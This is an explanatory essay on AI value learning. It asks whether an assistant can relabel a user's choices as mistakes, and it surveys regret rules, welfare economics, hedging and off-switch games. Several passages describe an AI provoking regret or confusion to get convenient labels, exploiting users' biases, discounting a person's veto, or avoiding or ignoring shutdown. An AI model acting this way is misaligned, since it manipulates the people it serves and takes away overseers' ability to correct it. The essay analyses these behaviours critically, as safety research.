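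*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes adapting people to the model instead. Most work on RLHF assumes that people compare two pieces of behaviour by the total reward in each, which may not be how they judge. Interfaces and training would lead people to express their preferences in the way the model assumes, without changing their underlying reward function. This could make feedback easier to interpret, but it can't help interpret trips that Ana has already made. Her reward function is also hidden, so it would be hard to confirm that training had changed only how she answered.

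Even a correct rule works only if its words refer to the right things. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if the learning process is "asking a parent", someone has to define "asking" and "parent". Suppose Ana's assistant follows the rule "do what she would say if asked". It might bury the question in a long form, ask while she was half asleep, or accept a reply that her brother typed on her phone. If the assistant can decide whether these count as asking Ana, it has the same kind of freedom that the designers tried to remove by not letting it decide which of her choices were mistakes.

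The designers may therefore need to correct the rule later, but allowing this would almost certainly make the process riggable again. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests a compromise in which the agent uses an uninfluenceable learning process but plans as if that process will never change. The agent then has no reason to prevent people from changing the process, and if it causes problems, they can replace it with one that simply returns the current reward function. The agent would still neglect whatever its next learning process might lead it to value.

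### What if the values are still forming?

A fixed target also has to exist before the agent can learn it, and Taylor describes a dispute over whether human values meet this condition. An optimist about value learning would say that the learning process should obviously treat a person's values as settled at the start, since the alternatives let the agent bias the result. A pessimist would reply that people's ultimate values don't exist at the start, because people construct them by reflecting over time. Value learning would then mean interpreting people, and the agent would somehow have to do this without biasing the result.

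Taylor thought each side was right about different values. "Narrow" values, such as whether someone is having a nice time, probably exist at the start, but "ambitious" values, about how the world should turn out in the long run, probably don't exist in enough detail to act on. Another commenter objected that a person's values are already implicit in their brain's algorithm, and asked why anyone should care about values that appear only after long reflection. Taylor answered that caring about the reflection can itself be a narrow value that the person has now. The brain's algorithm produces both behaviour and, eventually, ambitious values. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the values caused the behaviour, but they can't have caused behaviour that came before them.

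Armstrong distinguished narrow values, which come out the same in many hypothetical situations, from ambitious ones, which depend on the details. This suggests that designers could test values by applying the counterfactual formula with several default policies. If Ana would say that she wants to see her mother whether the assistant asks on Sunday, on Friday or after a long talk, the choice of default hardly matters, but if her answers would differ, choosing a default partly defines her values.

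Choosing which date's preferences the assistant should follow raises the same difficulty. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a user with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. The later request may be a lapse or a change of mind. If the assistant's target is what she wanted at the beginning, it will always treat the request as a lapse. Asking her again from time to time may not help, since by then the assistant may have influenced her to endorse what it does.

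The paper compares eight possible objectives for an AI when people's values change. The objective closest to counterfactual learning scores each moment by the values the person would have had by then if the AI had done nothing. This allows people to change their minds without the AI's help, but it gives no credit for changes the AI helps them make, even good ones. It can still lead the AI to change someone, as with Derek, the would-be poet, whose ambition would have lasted if the AI had left him alone.

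Stricter objectives tend to rule out nearly everything. One allows only actions that leave the person's values to develop exactly as they would have without the AI. Another, called ParetoUD, requires the AI's behaviour to score at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. For Bob, whom the AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist, only doing nothing passes either test. ParetoUD might let the AI do more for Ana, because having her mother to stay for a quiet weekend is good whether she values the visits or wants rest. But replacing a trip she would otherwise have made with a restful evening would fail the test.

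Making the AI short-sighted doesn't reliably help either. Converting Bob brings reward only later, so an AI that looks one step ahead leaves him alone. But clickbait gets attention immediately and loses users' trust later, so a short-sighted recommender chooses it, while a more far-sighted one may not. The paper finds flaws in all eight objectives and suggests that there may be no definitive notion of the best behaviour when values change. It still expresses cautious optimism, because people manage to help each other acceptably without such a notion.

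*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow "legitimate" changes in someone's moral preferences, such as those that reflect well-formed views, and may ignore others. It proposes weighting a person's judgements differently where the change is legitimate, and using methods that tolerate noise where their answers vary at random. Designers have to understand what caused the change to choose between these two approaches. If the agent could make that choice itself, it would again be deciding which of the person's choices were mistakes.

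*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make users' preferences more predictable, but also that anchoring people to their current values may prevent experiences that would have changed those values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) starts from the view that AI systems inevitably influence how preferences form, and proposes measuring and constraining that influence. In Ana's case, the company could withhold the assistant from a random group of users for a few months and compare how the two groups' views of their family visits changed. This wouldn't show what Ana would have wanted without the assistant, but it could show whether the assistant was moving users, on average, towards wishes that were easier to satisfy.

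## Can rules fixed in advance limit what counts as a mistake?

Protecting the learning process from Ana's assistant leaves open the question of which of her choices were mistakes. Its designers could settle part of that question by giving the assistant rules it must follow before it calls any choice a mistake.

Armstrong examined several candidate rules in two 2017 posts that share the main title *Normative assumptions*. Behaviour can't confirm a normative assumption, so the designers can only work out what each rule implies and ask whether they would accept the result as a definition of what Ana values.

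### Regret

Armstrong thinks the feeling of "I shouldn't have done that" is one of the main reasons people see themselves as having values they sometimes fail to act on. His first candidate assumption is therefore that regret, whether felt or stated, carries true information about a person's values.

*Normative assumptions* applies the regret rule to someone who has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the iPhone, so under the rule she prefers the sword. This doesn't show that she is rational, though. She might want the sword, want to lie about it, and be so bad at getting what she wants that she blurts out the truth. An observer could exclude this possibility by watching what she does beforehand. If she keeps trying to get the sword and keeps saying that she wanted it, the simplest reading is that she is rational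 in both respects. A preference for simple explanations can't separate values from mistakes on its own, but it can help when combined with the regret rule.

The rule would let the assistant call one of Ana's visits a mistake if she later wished she had stayed at home. She is usually glad she went, so most of her visits would count as evidence of what she wants.

But the assistant can provoke regret. It could book Ana a slow train with three changes and ask about the weekend when she gets home at midnight. She might well say she wishes she had stayed in, although what she regrets is the journey. Armstrong separates regret about an outcome from regret about one's own decision, such as "Why didn't I stop to think?", and the second kind leads people to see themselves as partly irrational. A rule that counted only the second kind would be harder to exploit. The assistant could still prevent regret,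 for instance by not telling Ana that her mother had been hoping to see her. Armstrong warns that designers who rely on regret without other assumptions may create an agent that just minimises regret. A commenter imagined a person who regrets every choice she makes, so that her regret can't be used to identify which choices were wrong.

People also don't always mean what they say about their regrets. Someone who unwraps a present from a relative will probably say she likes it even if she doesn't. The rule therefore needs a list of situations in which expressions of regret are reliable, and a long list of exceptions removes most of the benefit of a simple rule. If the assistant could write the list, it could dismiss Ana's "I'm glad I went" as politeness.

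### Asking, and how the question is put

A learner could be trained to discount the lies in what people say about their values, and then use everything they say. But the second *Normative assumptions* post points out that a database of statements labelled as lies is itself a collection of human answers. Ana could mislead the assistant again if she labelled her own remarks, and if her brother labelled them, the assistant would judge her views about family duty by his.

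The wording of the question can also change Ana's answer. Suppose the assistant asks, "Would you rather have a quiet evening than spend six hours on unreliable trains?" and she says yes. If it had asked, "Would you rather stay at home than see your mother?" she would have said no. Both questions are reasonable and both answers are honest, so an assistant that is allowed to choose the wording can determine the label. Giving her more time to reflect wouldn't solve this, because someone still decides which considerations to put to her and in what order. The designers could accept a verdict only if several wordings all lead to it. That would stop the assistant from choosing a question to get a particular label, but in this case it would leave the designers with no verdict.

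Armstrong uses anchoring to show how people judge what counts as a bias. Nearly everyone calls it a bias when an irrelevant number, such as part of a social security number, changes what someone will pay for a product. He then imagines a vendor who insults or compliments the customer, and bets that customers would pay more after a compliment. In a third version, the exchange is broadcast to the world. The behaviour is the same in all three cases, since something other than the product changes what the customer will pay. Yet he would call the first a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between. He concludes that rationality is mostly logic plus a theory of what shouldn't matter.

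So deciding whether Ana's visits are mistakes requires a view on whether guilt should matter. One person will think that feeling guilty about a lonely parent is part of loving her, and another, just as logically, will think of guilt as pressure that a free person would shake off.

Armstrong suggests using the stories people tell about themselves. In these stories, people have a few deep values, and they treat small isolated preferences as quirks they could lose without changing who they are. He proposes training an AI to recognise the main emotions and stories before it interprets people's answers. He expects this to be more stable than letting the AI form its own categories, but reports no test of the idea. This approach would probably protect Ana's visits, which seem much more like part of a story about family than a quirk. But he grants that people's stories are inconsistent and that different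 cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently. Ana may also tell a story in which she never puts herself first and is trying to change that.

### Preferences about preferences

Another option is to let Ana decide which of her own motives count. Armstrong proposes asking people whether the regret they expressed in a given situation is likely to be genuine. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, add broader "meta-preferences", such as wanting moral values to outrank matters of taste, or wanting to be rid of unconscious prejudices and fears.

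If Ana puts moral values above comfort, her visits don't count as mistakes, but they do if she wants to be free of fears she hasn't examined and the assistant counts her guilt among them. She could easily have both preferences, and the assistant would then need another rule to choose between them.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) explain why asking someone which of her conflicting choices to trust doesn't settle the conflict. Her answer is just another choice, made at a particular time and in a particular mood. Suppose she picks one option in advance and the other in the heat of the moment. If she is asked which choice should count, she has to answer in advance, so she answers under the same conditions as one of the choices in conflict. To give that answer special authority, she would need to make a further choice about whether to trust it, and there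 is no natural place to stop. The answers at different levels may also contradict each other.

Ana's case is similar. If the assistant asks her on Wednesday whether to trust what she says on Fridays or on Sundays, her answer is a third opinion. It may be sensible to let that answer settle the question, but the designers make that decision.

### When economists may overrule a choice

Human planners who want to steer people had a reason to find mistakes in people's choices before anyone built a value learner. A "nudge" steers people by changing how options are presented without removing any, for example by putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria counter. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, observe that the paternalism in such policies becomes more palatable if the planner can say that the choices people are being steered away from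 were mistakes by those people's own standards.

Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule gives planners very little room to relabel choices as mistakes. It ranks one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If she sometimes chooses each, the rule ranks neither above the other. No rule that always respects choice can rank more pairs of options than this one.

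Suppose Ana has usually visited her mother when she could have rested, but has stayed at home on a few weekends. The rule then ranks neither option above the other, and the assistant can't conclude that she really wants rest. If she has always chosen to have her mother stay with her when that was possible, the rule ranks this third option above both.

The rule has two weaknesses as a safeguard. If the assistant may pick any option that no other option beats, it can arrange a restful evening every week without calling anything a mistake. It can also create a tie. Suppose Ana had always chosen to visit. The assistant could wait until eleven at night on the Friday of an exhausting week to offer her the choice. If she picks rest even once, visiting is no longer unambiguously better. The assistant could never make rest come out ahead, because her earlier visits stay on the record, but a tie is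 enough to let it choose rest for her. The designers could close this gap by requiring the assistant to leave ties to Ana.

Someone must also decide what counts as the same option. If a visit chosen on Friday and a visit chosen on Sunday counted as different options, Ana's choices would never conflict, but the assistant could learn nothing from them about what to arrange for her. Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating features of the outcome from features of the act of choosing. A car's colour is part of the option because it stays the same whoever picks the car, while the time when a person chooses is one of the circumstances, since it does not carry over when a planner chooses for her. They accept that analysts will sometimes disagree about how to classify a feature.

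The basic rule would leave many real conflicts unresolved, so they also allow planners to set a choice aside if evidence from outside the choices themselves shows that the person misunderstood what was on offer. Suppose a man picks one option when he hears both described, and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or he is blind, the first choice is the better guide to what he wants, because he couldn't read the written part. Similarly, American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out is poor evidence that they wanted to be hit, because they hadn't checked for oncoming cars.

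On this account, a mistake is a choice that a person makes because she misunderstands her options, and that conflicts with the choices she makes when she understands them. The error is in what she believes about her options, so the planner never has to judge her aims. Ana makes a mistake if she sets off for the station without knowing that the line is closed. If she knows about the trains, the cost and how tired she will be, and goes because she would feel guilty otherwise, she has misunderstood nothing, so the visit doesn't count as a mistake.

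Of the rules considered so far, this one gives the assistant the least freedom to relabel Ana's visits as mistakes. Finding a small fact she had overlooked, such as the weather forecast, would not be enough, because the assistant would also have to show that she stays at home when she knows the forecast. But the rule also excludes many choices that people call mistakes. Alice knows exactly what a donut is when she gives in to temptation, so the rule would not count her choice as a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel treat choices made under the influence of drug-related cues as suspect, but they rely on evidence from neuroscience that addictive substances disrupt the brain's system for predicting rewards, and there is no such evidence for an ordinary weakness for donuts.

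An agent that controls how Ana sees her options can create the misunderstanding. The assistant might mention a timetable change only in the last line of a long message. If Ana plans a visit without reading that far, the assistant could then set her choice aside. Bernheim and Rangel say that the complexity of a choice could also be a reason to suspect it, so a confusing booking screen might cast doubt on every choice she makes there. When nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, they would let planners substitute the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound. An assistant could exploit this too, by deciding who is similar to Ana. The designers would need to bar the assistant from relying on any confusion that it caused or could have cleared up.

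A simpler rule would be to follow whatever Ana chooses most often. Bernheim and Rangel reject this because there are many ways to count. A planner can increase the number of situations in which a person makes a particular choice. An assistant that offered Ana the same choice every Friday night would soon make rest her most frequent choice. A person may also think most clearly in a situation that is rare.

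### Is there a rational self beneath the errors?

Many economists have a more ambitious aim, which is to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned without error. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. In their view, it assumes that each person contains an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, and that the shell causes every mistake. They argue that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

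In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug first and asked what they would sell it for valued it at a median of $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but nothing in the experiment shows whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Similarly, office workers who chose a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they tended to be hungrier. Their choices conflict, but rationality alone doesn't determine whether they should eat an apple or a Mars bar.

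Asking what a perfect reasoner would choose may not settle which choices are mistakes. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, a version of Joe with the same feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find that neither is better overall and feel drawn to whichever is at the front. Acting on that feeling would break no rule of sound reasoning. A planner who asks what Joe would choose if he reasoned perfectly would then get an answer that depends on where the planner put the cake.

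A value learner that must satisfy "what Ana would want if she made no errors" may therefore be looking for something that doesn't exist, and will have to supply an answer itself. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a related objection, criticising AI research for neglecting how people construct their preferences.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality (roughly, how a person reasons) from structural rationality (roughly, whether her attitudes fit together). Beck argues that purification can rely on the structural kind and so needs no inner agent. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't help much with relabelling. If what Ana says on Friday conflicts with what she says on Sunday, she must give up one of the statements to be consistent, but the need for consistency doesn't determine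 which.

Infante and colleagues do accept some mistakes as uncontroversial. When energy suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs and a customer fails to find the cheapest, it is safe to assume she would have preferred to pay less. This is close to Bernheim and Rangel's test, since the customer misunderstood her options. So critics and defenders of correcting people's choices agree most readily about errors of fact, and a cautious designer could let the assistant correct only those.

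Public choice, the branch of economics that assumes officials pursue their own interests, gives a reason to worry about who applies the label, even when the definition is good. A cafeteria manager who earns more on fruit will find it easy to believe that customers who take cake are making a mistake. Infante and colleagues mention nudges that get people to pay their taxes on time, which help the public finances but don't correct any error in how taxpayers pursue their own interests. An official who wanted the revenue could still describe late payment as a failure of self-control. Human institutions deal with this partly by separating the person who judges from the person who benefits. For the assistant, that would mean having the definition applied by someone else who isn't also rewarded for the number of satisfied wishes.

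### A burden of proof that ignores convenience

The designers could set a standard of proof, as courts do, so that the assistant can't treat a choice as a mistake just because that would be convenient. Suppose it must plan as if Ana values her visits unless the evidence makes it at least 90% likely that they are mistakes, however hard the visits are to arrange. If it starts at 20%, it needs evidence that favours "mistake" by a factor of 36 to move the odds from 1:4 to 9:1.

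This is a strong protection if the assistant weighs its evidence correctly. If Ana does value the visits, correctly weighed evidence has at most a 1 in 36 chance (about 3%) of ever reaching a factor of 36 against her. This limit, called Ville's inequality, holds even if the assistant chooses the questions and stops as soon as it gets a favorable result.

The limit fails if the assistant weighs the evidence wrongly. Suppose Ana always answers "it was only guilt" on Fridays, but the rule treats that answer as three times more likely if the visits are mistakes, whatever the day. After three Fridays, the rule counts the evidence as favouring "mistake" by a factor of 27, and after four by 81. A burden of proof makes relabelling harder but no less rewarding, so the assistant still has the same motive to reach the threshold.

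The assistant could also be selective about what it investigates. If it looks for mistakes only among wishes that are hard to satisfy, it may apply the 90% threshold faithfully and still make all its errors in its own favour. The rule would have to keep convenience from affecting which choices the assistant examines, as well as the verdicts it reaches. A separate part of the system could, for example, examine all of Ana's regular choices without access to the planner's chances of success. Even then, convenience would influence the verdicts again if developers tried several versions of that part and kept the one with the most satisfied users.

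A high threshold also loses value when the person really is mistaken. If the assistant is honestly 80% sure that Ana wants rest, the rule still makes it arrange a visit, with an expected value of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, instead of a restful evening, with an expected value of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The rule also protects people only from having their preferences treated as mistakes, not from having their mistakes treated as preferences. In the heroin model, the harm came from counting a craving as a preference, and a presumption that choices show what people want would make that error more likely. The designers need a different presumption for behaviour that the AI itself has caused.

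### The danger of an accurate mistake model

Most of these rules work better if the assistant understands human error. It can't judge whether Ana's regret is sincere, or whether she has overlooked something, without knowing when people misreport their feelings and what they fail to notice. Gorman and Armstrong argue that this knowledge is dangerous.

They simulate a system that recommends one video a day from 1,000 and is rewarded if the user watches it to the end. Five features of each video relate to the user's preferences, such as genre. Another five relate to irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. If Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, the probability that she watches the whole video is:

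P(watch) = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

Only the preferences affect how much she benefits. A video she watches is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to her, compared with 0 for whatever else she would have done.

| | Videos watched in full | Average reward to the user |
|---|---|---|
| System that knows her preferences and weaknesses, and picks the video she is most likely to finish | about 77% | about −2.4 |
| System that picks the video she would most prefer | about 46% | about +3 |

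Systems initially given only the user's preferences or only her weaknesses were equally good at getting her to watch, because the formula treats the two alike. But the system given her preferences did her less harm at first, since it could attract her only with videos she liked. It then learned her weaknesses from what she watched, and her reward fell. The system given her weaknesses exploited them as much as it could at first and did less harm later. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, however powerful the AI is.

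The model supports a narrower claim, that the manipulative system leaves users worse off than the other system would. Whether it also leaves them worse off than watching no videos depends on the assumed value of their time. If each video they watched were worth 5 more, the average reward would rise to roughly +1.5 with the manipulative system and +5.3 with the other, so users would be better off with either than with no videos. The experiment also doesn't involve relabelling, because the recommender never decides what users value. It exploits their weaknesses to reach a fixed goal.

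Knowing what distorts a person's choices matters for relabelling because an agent can also use that knowledge to get the evidence it wants. An assistant that knows Ana says "guilt" when she is tired can correct for her tiredness, or it can wait until she is tired. Which it does depends on how it is scored. Gorman and Armstrong also mention a field study of a recommender system in which people sometimes clicked because they couldn't find what they were looking for. A system built to maximise clicks would treat their frustration as interest and frustrate them more.

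Gorman and Armstrong advise teaching AI systems human values directly, instead of teaching them the biases and having them deduce the values from behaviour. *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) recommends that AIs learn preferences that are labelled as preferences. But someone has to supply the labels, and Gorman and Armstrong consider a full list of the necessary assumptions too complex to write by hand. They expect programmers to try out some assumptions, watch what the AI does and revise them. Until that process is finished, the AI has the wrong goals, and if it is powerful enough it may try to prevent the next revision. The simulation also suggests that an AI wouldn't stay ignorant of people's biases for long, since the system that began with only preferences soon worked out the rest.

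### What developers have written down

AI companies now publish rules for how their models should treat users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, tells Claude to "treat users like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them", according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains its equivalent document, asks models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and the company does not want its models to pursue it independently. It gives respect for human autonomy as a reason. It also says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions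 on a very broad scale.

Both principles weigh against overriding a clear request. If Ana asks for a train ticket, an assistant that follows either principle should look for one, not for reasons she would be happier at home. They give less guidance when she hasn't asked for anything specific. A chain of command determines whose instructions count, but if Ana tells the assistant to plan a weekend she will enjoy, it can obey her completely and still have to decide whether she enjoys her visits. An assistant could also accept that she is capable of deciding what is good for her, then claim that a particular choice came from guilt and not from her own judgment, because the words of a written rule need interpreting just as "mistake" does.

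A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour either. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, describes the document as a crucial part of training that directly shapes how Claude behaves, but warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. The constitution also notes that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it, so a company that built Ana's assistant on one of those couldn't assume that the same principles applied. The models that Howe and Carroll trained interpreted written principles in ways that favoured whatever their training had rewarded.

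A rule requiring the assistant to distrust convenient conclusions would address relabelling more directly. It could help when the assistant concludes "mistake" by reasoning and can see that this would make its task easier. It would do little if the developers had kept the version that saw guilt everywhere, because that version would have no reason to connect its opinion of Ana with its success rate.

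A published rule gives outsiders something to check. If a company commits to treating wishes alike whether they are easy or hard to satisfy, an auditor can compare how often its assistant overrides each kind. A large gap would show the auditor which conversations to read first, but it wouldn't prove that the assistant was relabelling choices as mistakes, since hard wishes may be unwise more often.

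## Does hedging or deferring to the person remove the gain?

The safeguards so far are meant to make Ana's assistant judge honestly whether her visits are mistakes. Its designers could instead leave that question open and have the assistant choose a plan that does tolerably well either way, or have it propose a plan that Ana can veto.

### Planning for the worst interpretation

A hedging agent keeps a list of possible reward functions and picks the plan with the highest worst-case score across them. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) gives an example with two routes and several reward functions consistent with an expert's behaviour. The top route scores 70 in the worst case and the bottom route 90, so the agent takes the bottom route. The agent needs no probabilities for the reward functions, so it has none to shift in its own favour.

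Each of the assistant's two plans for Ana scores 0 under one of the accounts, but the assistant can choose between the plans at random. If it arranges a visit with probability p, its expected score is 0.3p if she values the visits and 0.95(1 − p) if they are mistakes. The lower of these scores is highest when the two are equal, at p = 0.76. The expected score is then 0.228 under either account, so neither label gives the assistant a higher score. By its original weights, arranging a visit every time would score 0.24, which is only slightly more than 0.228.

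This works only if the assistant scores the lottery as a whole. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) examines a method that instead gives each answer the lowest reward that any remaining reward function assigns to it. If the evidence allows either of two answers to be the good one, both get 0 and the method can't choose between them.

Milder versions of hedging are already used for language models, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives several of them from one formula. When the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the formula subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance from the average reward. The average still depends on the agent's weights, so the agent can still gain by relabelling. With a penalty of half the variance, the score for arranging a visit falls from 0.24 to about 0.23. But an assistant that has declared the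 visits mistakes has no uncertainty left to penalise and still expects 0.95 from a restful evening, so the penalty slightly increases the gain from false certainty.

### The list and the scale

Full hedging removes the gain from shifting weights, but the assistant can still gain by dropping accounts from the list. If it may remove "Ana values the visits", its worst score rises from 0.228 to 0.95. The designers therefore have to decide which accounts stay on the list.

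They can't keep every account that fits her behaviour, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the opposite of any reward function fits too. Adding the opposites of Ana's two accounts lowers the lottery's worst score to −0.228. Doing nothing scores 0 under all four accounts, so the assistant does nothing.

The result also depends on how the designers scale the accounts. If they add 1 to every outcome under the account on which Ana values the visits, her predicted behaviour stays the same, but that account can no longer be the worst case, so the assistant always arranges a restful evening. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that if rewards can be arbitrarily large, the worst possible loss is infinite whatever the agent does. Limiting each reward to between −1 and 1 avoids this, but it is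 unclear what bias the limit introduces. They also think worst-case planning may be too cautious and is generally hard to compute, and they prefer a form of averaging.

An agent can also hedge by minimising its worst-case regret, which *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) calls minimax regret. Adding a constant to an account doesn't change regret, because it raises the best available score by the same amount. But for Ana, this rule reverses the lottery. The assistant arranges a visit only 24% of the time, because missing a likely restful evening is a bigger loss than missing an unlikely visit. Both rules are reasonable ways to guard against the worst case, but they lead to nearly opposite treatment of Ana.

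Regret has its own problem with scale. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that multiplying a reward function by ten multiplies the regret by ten. If the designers did this to the reward function under which Ana values her visits, the share of visits would rise from 24% to about 76%.

The first kind of hedging also favours whichever account is hardest to satisfy. If the trains got worse and an attempted visit succeeded only 10% of the time, the assistant would attempt visits about 90% of the time, even if it thought Ana probably wanted rest. This is the reverse of the bias that relabelling produces, but it isn't obviously better for her. Since the assistant ignores how probable each account is, nothing Ana says affects its choice unless her words rule out an account completely.

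### The off-switch game

If the agent defers to Ana, she can stop a plan that she doesn't want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. As in the cooperative game, the robot aims to maximise the human's reward.

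A perfectly rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore never worse for the robot than its other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The robot has this reason to wait only because the human's decision is evidence about U. If lightning tripped the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from being switched off about whether the action was good.

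People also make mistakes. In an invented case, an action is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. If the robot acts alone, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If it defers to someone who judges the action correctly with probability q, she allows a good action with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, so deferring is worth:

0.7 × 10 × q − 0.3 × 10 × (1 − q) = 10q − 3

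Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 7, compared with 6 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 3 for someone who is right 60% of the time. The robot does better by deferring only if q, the person's probability of being right, is above 0.7, which is also the robot's confidence that the action is good. This threshold always equals the robot's confidence when the possible gain and loss are equal, so in that case the robot defers only if it thinks the person is more likely to be right than it is.

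The more confident a robot is about U, therefore, the more reliable a person must be for the robot to have reason to defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no doubt about U has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational human. They say, for example, that an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

Designers could encourage deference by making the robot less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between a robot that overrides people and one too inefficient to help them.

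### When the veto looks like a mistake

The person's reliability, q, is part of the robot's mistake model. A robot that lowers its estimate of q from 0.9 to 0.6 no longer has a reason to defer. But it doesn't gain by lowering the estimate in advance, because it then expects 4 from acting alone instead of 6 from deferring.

The robot can gain after a veto by deciding that the person is less reliable. If the person is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9), a veto reduces the probability that the action is good from 0.7 to about 0.21. Going ahead would then be worth about −5.9, so the robot accepts the veto and gets 0. If the robot decides that the person is right only 60% of the time, the same veto leaves the probability at about 0.61, and going ahead is worth about 2.2. Ana might tell her assistant to cancel a restful weekend and book the train, and the assistant could attribute this to guilt as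 well. The robot could still go ahead if the veto is only a request it can decline, whereas a switch that cuts the power would stop it whatever it concluded.

A robot may also dismiss an order without gaining from it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a human's preferences from the orders it receives and decides each time whether to obey. If its model of the human is correct, the best such robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and it does better if the human is not perfectly rational. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate about whether this kind of disobedience is desirable or a flaw.

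Whether hedging or deferring removes the gain depends on whether the robot has the right model of what the person cares about. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out something the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Suppose Ana's assistant can represent comfort, cost and time, but not family ties. No weighting of these would explain why she would spend six hours on unreliable trains, so her order to book them will look like an error. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, which is a reason to give an assistant too many possible values rather than too few.

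If a robot misjudges how noisy the human is, the error does less harm when the robot uses the reward function that best fits the human's orders. The error only rescales that function, so the same action is still best. But a robot that combines the orders with prior beliefs gives the orders too much or too little weight. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

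They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders (ten in their simulation) and checks, for each one, whether its model would recommend following the order if given only that order as evidence. If it often would not, the robot stays obedient. The test helped in their simulation, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes an error that a test like this can miss. A robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one sees the human repeatedly choose what looks like a single action. It predicts her choices perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad one.

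The same paper shows how a small programming error can remove deference. A robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 or −50 to the human, depending on what she values. Because of a wrong sign in its code, it calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. It then prefers that action whatever she values, so it learns nothing useful from an instruction to shut down and ignores it. If the code has this error 10% of the time, and the risky action is harmful half the time, the human loses 50 in 5% of cases. Those cases lower her average payoff by 2.5, and her payoff can never exceed 2.

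### Recent results with fallible people

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, have a robot learn a person's tastes from her choices, such as which amount of butter makes a better risotto. She may choose wrongly when two options are almost equally good. They find that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is still uncertain about her tastes. But they assume that the robot and the person both know from the start how noisy her choices are, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same assumption. The robot in these models never has to work out how reliable the person is, which is where Ana's assistant could go wrong.

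Other results show that deference can fail even when the person makes no mistakes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where the human and the AI have different information, an AI that helps a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not defer because it does not value learning or because it may not be certain that it would learn the person's actual preferences. The version of Ana's assistant that scored plans by its current weights did not value learning, since it preferred not to ask her.

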